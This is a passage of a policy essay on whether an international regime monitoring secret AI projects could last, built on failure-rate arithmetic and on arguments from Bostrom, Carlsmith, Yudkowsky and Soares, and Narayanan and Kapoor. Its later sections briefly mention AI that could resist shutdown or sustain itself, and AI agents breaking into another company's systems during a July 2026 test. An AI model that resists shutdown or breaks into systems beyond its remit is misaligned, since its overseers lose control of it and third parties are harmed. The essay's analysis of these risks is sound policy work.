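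Tests with decoy projects could provide evidence much faster. The yearly failure rate is roughly the number of secret projects that begin each year multiplied by the share that monitors miss. If one project began every 20 years on average, monitors could miss up to 4 per cent of them and still meet the 0.2 per cent target. Finding 74 decoys in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that monitors miss no more than 4 per cent of decoys. But the result would apply to real projects only if the decoys were as hard to find, and a government with a real project would have more reason to hide it well.

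### A failure rate that keeps falling

If the failure rate stays the same, however low, the regime will eventually fail. It has a chance of lasting forever only if the rate keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves in each later decade. The yearly rates then add up to 10 per cent over the first decade, 5 per cent over the second, and so on, towards a total of 20 per cent. The chance of never failing is about e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent.

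| Chance of at least one failure | Rate halves each decade | Rate stays at 1% | Rate doubles each decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Within 30 years | 16% | 26% | 51% |
| Within 50 years | 18% | 39% | 96% |
| Ever | 18% | 100% | 100% |

More than half of the risk in the halving case comes in the first decade, so a regime that started badly could not make up for it later. By the sixth decade, the yearly rate would have to be about one in 3,200. Inspectors might lower the rate by studying the projects they found and improving their equipment. They would also have to avoid the decline in effort that let malaria return in many countries.

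The rate could instead rise. Better training methods would make secret projects smaller, and Barnett adds several political causes. People may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, and investors may lose money if progress stops. AI companies could lobby against the restrictions and use their own systems to sway public opinion. If countries outside the American and Chinese alliances became important in AI, more governments would have to agree. A war between the United States and China would probably end cooperation on inspections.

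These causes could also reinforce one another. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain, and judges that eight of them could either lead states to refuse international inspection or make a refusal more damaging. One bad year could therefore raise the risk for many years, which the simple formula leaves out.

### A model of hidden nuclear programmes

Nobody has estimated *h* for an AI treaty, but there is a comparable model for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) calculates the chance that at least one secret weapons programme would escape detection within ten years if AI made such programmes easier to hide.

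One estimate assumes that about ten countries have the technical knowledge to start a secret programme and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year in total. This was checked against the four clear cases that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They amount to about 0.11 a year, or 0.06 without the two programmes that began before 1991. The true number of attempts may be higher, because the count leaves out programmes that nobody discovered.

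In the model, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with a score of 20. The chance of finding a programme depends on the gap between the two scores and never falls below 10 per cent. Detection improves in two modest steps over the decade, while concealment improves at one of three speeds. The table gives the chance that at least one programme goes undetected in ten years. In the last two columns, more countries try when concealment has a large lead, so there can be up to four times as many attempts.

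| Time for concealment to double at first | Ordinary detection | Three large, early improvements in detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Improved detection, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost removes the risk when concealment improves slowly, but makes little difference when concealment improves fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case, governments would gain more by controlling the technology itself, or by giving countries less reason to want nuclear weapons, than by improving detection.

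The failure rate behind the 16 per cent figure also rises steeply. According to the model's formulas, inspectors miss almost nothing for the first five years. Concealment overtakes detection just after the sixth year, and by the tenth year inspectors miss about 90 per cent of programmes. The failure rate is then about 4.5 per cent a year. If it stayed there for another decade, the chance of an undetected programme over the 20 years would be about 46 per cent.

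Most of the model's inputs are judgements. Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and say the settings for extra attempts rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They also misjudge the effect of raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent in the fastest scenarios. Under their formula, the expected number of undetected programmes falls by only about 6 per cent, but they write that the change would halve the risk.

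The percentages therefore don't apply to AI, though the failure rate would probably rise there too. A treaty that starts with very good detection could lose it within a few years if hiding gets easier more quickly than searching improves.

### What does one failure cost?

Disease campaigns can survive many failures. In October 1977 Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, caught smallpox after riding in a car with two infected children for no more than 15 minutes. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire-fighting* (2022) recounts that contact tracers missed him because the journey was so short. When the eradication team learned he was ill, it vaccinated 54,777 people in two weeks and set up checkpoints around the city. Nobody else in Merca caught the disease, and Maalin's was the last natural case in the world.

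A failure can make the next one less harmful. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking waste pipe at a British site shared by a high-security laboratory and a vaccine factory, and caused an outbreak in livestock. Soon after the factory got its licence back, the virus leaked into the drains again. Engineers had improved the drains after the first leak, so this time the virus did not reach the countryside.

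Some failures of an AI treaty would leave time for a similar recovery. If inspectors found a secret project after three years but before it had trained a dangerous system, they could seize its chips and find out how it had evaded them, although the researchers would still know any new methods they had discovered. But if the project had already trained such a system, nobody could prove that every copy was gone. If the system could also resist being shut down, finding it might achieve nothing.

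Barnett's ratings of how hard different setbacks would be to reverse include several that concern politics or research:

| Setback | How hard to reverse | What governments might still try |
|---|---|---|
| A state refuses inspection | Reversible | Satellites, power data and chip sales records |
| Governments will not punish violations | Reversible | A credible threat to disrupt forbidden projects |
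| Developers learn to train across many small sites | Difficult | Tighter limits on small clusters, searches of internet traffic |
| Research restrictions fail | Difficult | Tracking and interviewing researchers |
| Someone invents a far more efficient kind of AI | Almost impossible | Monitoring how people run AI as well as how they train it |
| Someone releases AI that can sustain itself | Almost impossible | Extreme measures such as shutting down the internet, which might fail |

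How reliable monitoring must be depends on how many of its failures are irreversible. Suppose that monitors have a 2 per cent chance each year of missing a project at first, but find nine in ten of the missed projects before they do irreversible harm. Over 50 years, the chance of missing at least one project is 64 per cent, but the chance of an irreversible failure is only about 10 per cent. Late detection is therefore still valuable, though it would be less valuable if the time available to respond shrank during the treaty, as it does in Gan's model of a pause.

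Governments also may not know when they are close to an irreversible failure. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. But this advice offers no obvious point at which governments have done enough, and the same uncertainty could justify nearly any restriction.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies for which even one failure might be too many. In what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom (2019) argues that continued technological progress may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing and at cooperating with one another. In his best-known example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not get rid of those materials, and the threat of punishment would not deter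 everybody.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping 8,000 attackers, the police would need about a 99.999 per cent chance of stopping each one. If a technology let one person destroy civilisation, 4,000 attackers would be almost as dangerous as 8,000. Bostrom suggests that persuading half of them to give up might cut the overall risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

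To illustrate what prevention might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a device around the neck that would send video and sound to AI systems, which would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He does not recommend this system. He mostly leaves out the drawbacks of such surveillance and says that any final judgement would have to include them.

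*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises the objection that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good objection for bombs but a weaker one for superintelligence, because a developer could cause a catastrophe while expecting to do good. For now, a better objection is that building superintelligence probably takes a great many chips, so governments can monitor data centres without watching everyone. If a few ordinary computers were ever enough, the problem would be much more like Bostrom's example, and catching every project might require surveillance of private life.

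### The dangers of a permanent monitor

Surveillance powerful enough to find every secret AI project would also be useful to a dictator. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI and considers concentrated power one of its main dangers. He thinks checking that nobody anywhere is doing forbidden research would require much more frightening surveillance than controlling chips would.

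The danger grows if the regime also decides when AI development may resume. Within one country, a regulator can approve a new aircraft without building aircraft itself. No comparable neutral body exists between rival powers. To show an international panel that a new system was safe, developers might have to reveal how it worked, which would raise the same fear of spying that already makes inspections hard to agree on. Governments could avoid this by pooling their secrets in one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose its decisions on the rest. Either arrangement would concentrate a great deal of power.

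The formula for missed projects also applies to this danger. If a permanent monitoring body had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of coming under the control of people who abused its powers, the chance over 50 years would be about 10 per cent. A government that worries about a 10 per cent risk of a missed project has reason to worry about this too, since a monitor with enough power might be impossible to remove.

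Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness, and including sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards would make the regime less likely to last. If governments voted on renewal every ten years and each vote had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the regime would have a 19 per cent chance of lapsing within 50 years. Divided oversight could also slow the response to a violation.

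Carlsmith responds to those who would therefore reject restraint altogether by arguing that unrestricted AI development could also concentrate power. A company or government that built superintelligence first might be able to rule without anyone's permission. A pause might give other institutions time to prepare for this. Carlsmith does not claim to know which danger is greater, and expects the answer to depend on how governments enforce the pause. Carlsmith worries most about a single country imposing it through military dominance.

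### Buying time

Even the most prominent supporters of a ban do not think it could last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. But in a supplement to the book, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that they expect researchers to eventually find much more efficient AI methods, or someone to get around the ban. They think a permanent balance would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would not want one even if it didn't.

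Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They argue that scientists normally learn by trial and error, which will not work if the first serious mistake with superintelligence is fatal. Much more intelligent researchers might get it right the first time. They consider this the best plan they know of, but not certain to work.

The plan would need a ban lasting 50 years if the biological research takes 10 years, the first children to benefit take 25 years to grow up, and their own work on AI takes another 15. At a 1 per cent yearly failure rate, the ban would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting that long. Carlsmith thinks biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade even with help from AI, and notes that enhanced people might also seek power for themselves. Copying human brains into software might be faster, but Carlsmith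 cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this.

If building superintelligence soon would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a plan with a 39 per cent chance of failure is still far better than no plan. Decades of suppression are much harder to defend if researchers could make superintelligence reasonably safe within a few years, because the extra time would then add risk for little gain.

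Carlsmith thinks that a large group of countries controlling chips could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but doubts that they could do so for decades, mainly because AI methods would improve. Even a few years could be very useful, since researchers would probably make the easiest safety discoveries first. Carlsmith would have AI systems do much of this research, so the pause would have to leave them enough computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people at today's level of intelligence should attempt the task at all.

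Waiting is also risky, because other disasters can happen in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence could largely end these risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than the risk it adds by prolonging these other dangers.

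Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe starts at 40 per cent and that each year of safety research removes a quarter of what remains. The first year lowers it by 10 percentage points, but the ninth lowers it by only about one. Someone who thinks a year's delay is as bad as a one-point rise in the chance of catastrophe would end the pause after about nine years. Someone who thinks it is only as bad as a 0.1-point rise, because they care far more about future generations than about their own survival, would continue for about 17. Any yearly chance that the regime fails makes delay worse and shortens both pauses.

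Carlsmith reports that a 2026 analysis by Bostrom, which considers only people alive now, generally favours a pause of at most a few years. This holds even when the initial risk is very high, because the result depends on how quickly the risk falls. Carlsmith would accept a longer delay because he gives more weight to future people. But he rejects the demand that developers prove AI safe before continuing, since a world that waited for complete proof could suffer a different catastrophe first.

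### Living with failures

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend preparing for failures rather than trying to prevent every one. This approach, resilience, means acting in advance so that shocks do less harm. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would depend on a single barrier, which improving methods constantly weaken. Maintaining that barrier would require increasingly harsh controls. Restricting AI this way would also leave many businesses relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them.

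In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that computer worms were defeated because software companies released fixes faster, improved their testing and paid people to report flaws, not because governments restricted access to computers. For AI, they recommend helping schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own systems, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether an attacker uses a licensed model, a stolen one or none at all. They warn that if governments rely on restrictions instead, the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail.

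Fire safety shows how well resilience can work. Large fires regularly destroyed cities until governments changed building rules, and inventors and fire services found better ways to detect and fight fires. Works in Progress reports that American fire departments still attend about 1,000 house fires a day, but these very rarely spread to neighbouring buildings. The United States spent about $273 billion on preventing and fighting fires in 2014, several times what the fires themselves cost it. Resilience also requires permanent effort, but a single lapse seldom destroys a city.

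The comparison holds only if there is a limit to how far one fire can spread. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames, so the planet's inhabitants have had no small fires to learn from. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first person to ignite the sand could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen leaves open whether any technology on Earth is like this.

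Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, a speculative risk, because further research might show that the risk is zero. They also expect companies to notice dangerous behaviour early, since a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that expectation, because AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. But people did discover the attack and learn from it, as the argument for resilience would lead us to expect.

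Despite their different conclusions, the two sides could agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and building early-warning systems, all of which a restraint regime would also need. In their later essay, they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides disagree most about openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend them as a way to spread defensive tools and prevent monopolies, but acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but governments could not recall models that had already been released.
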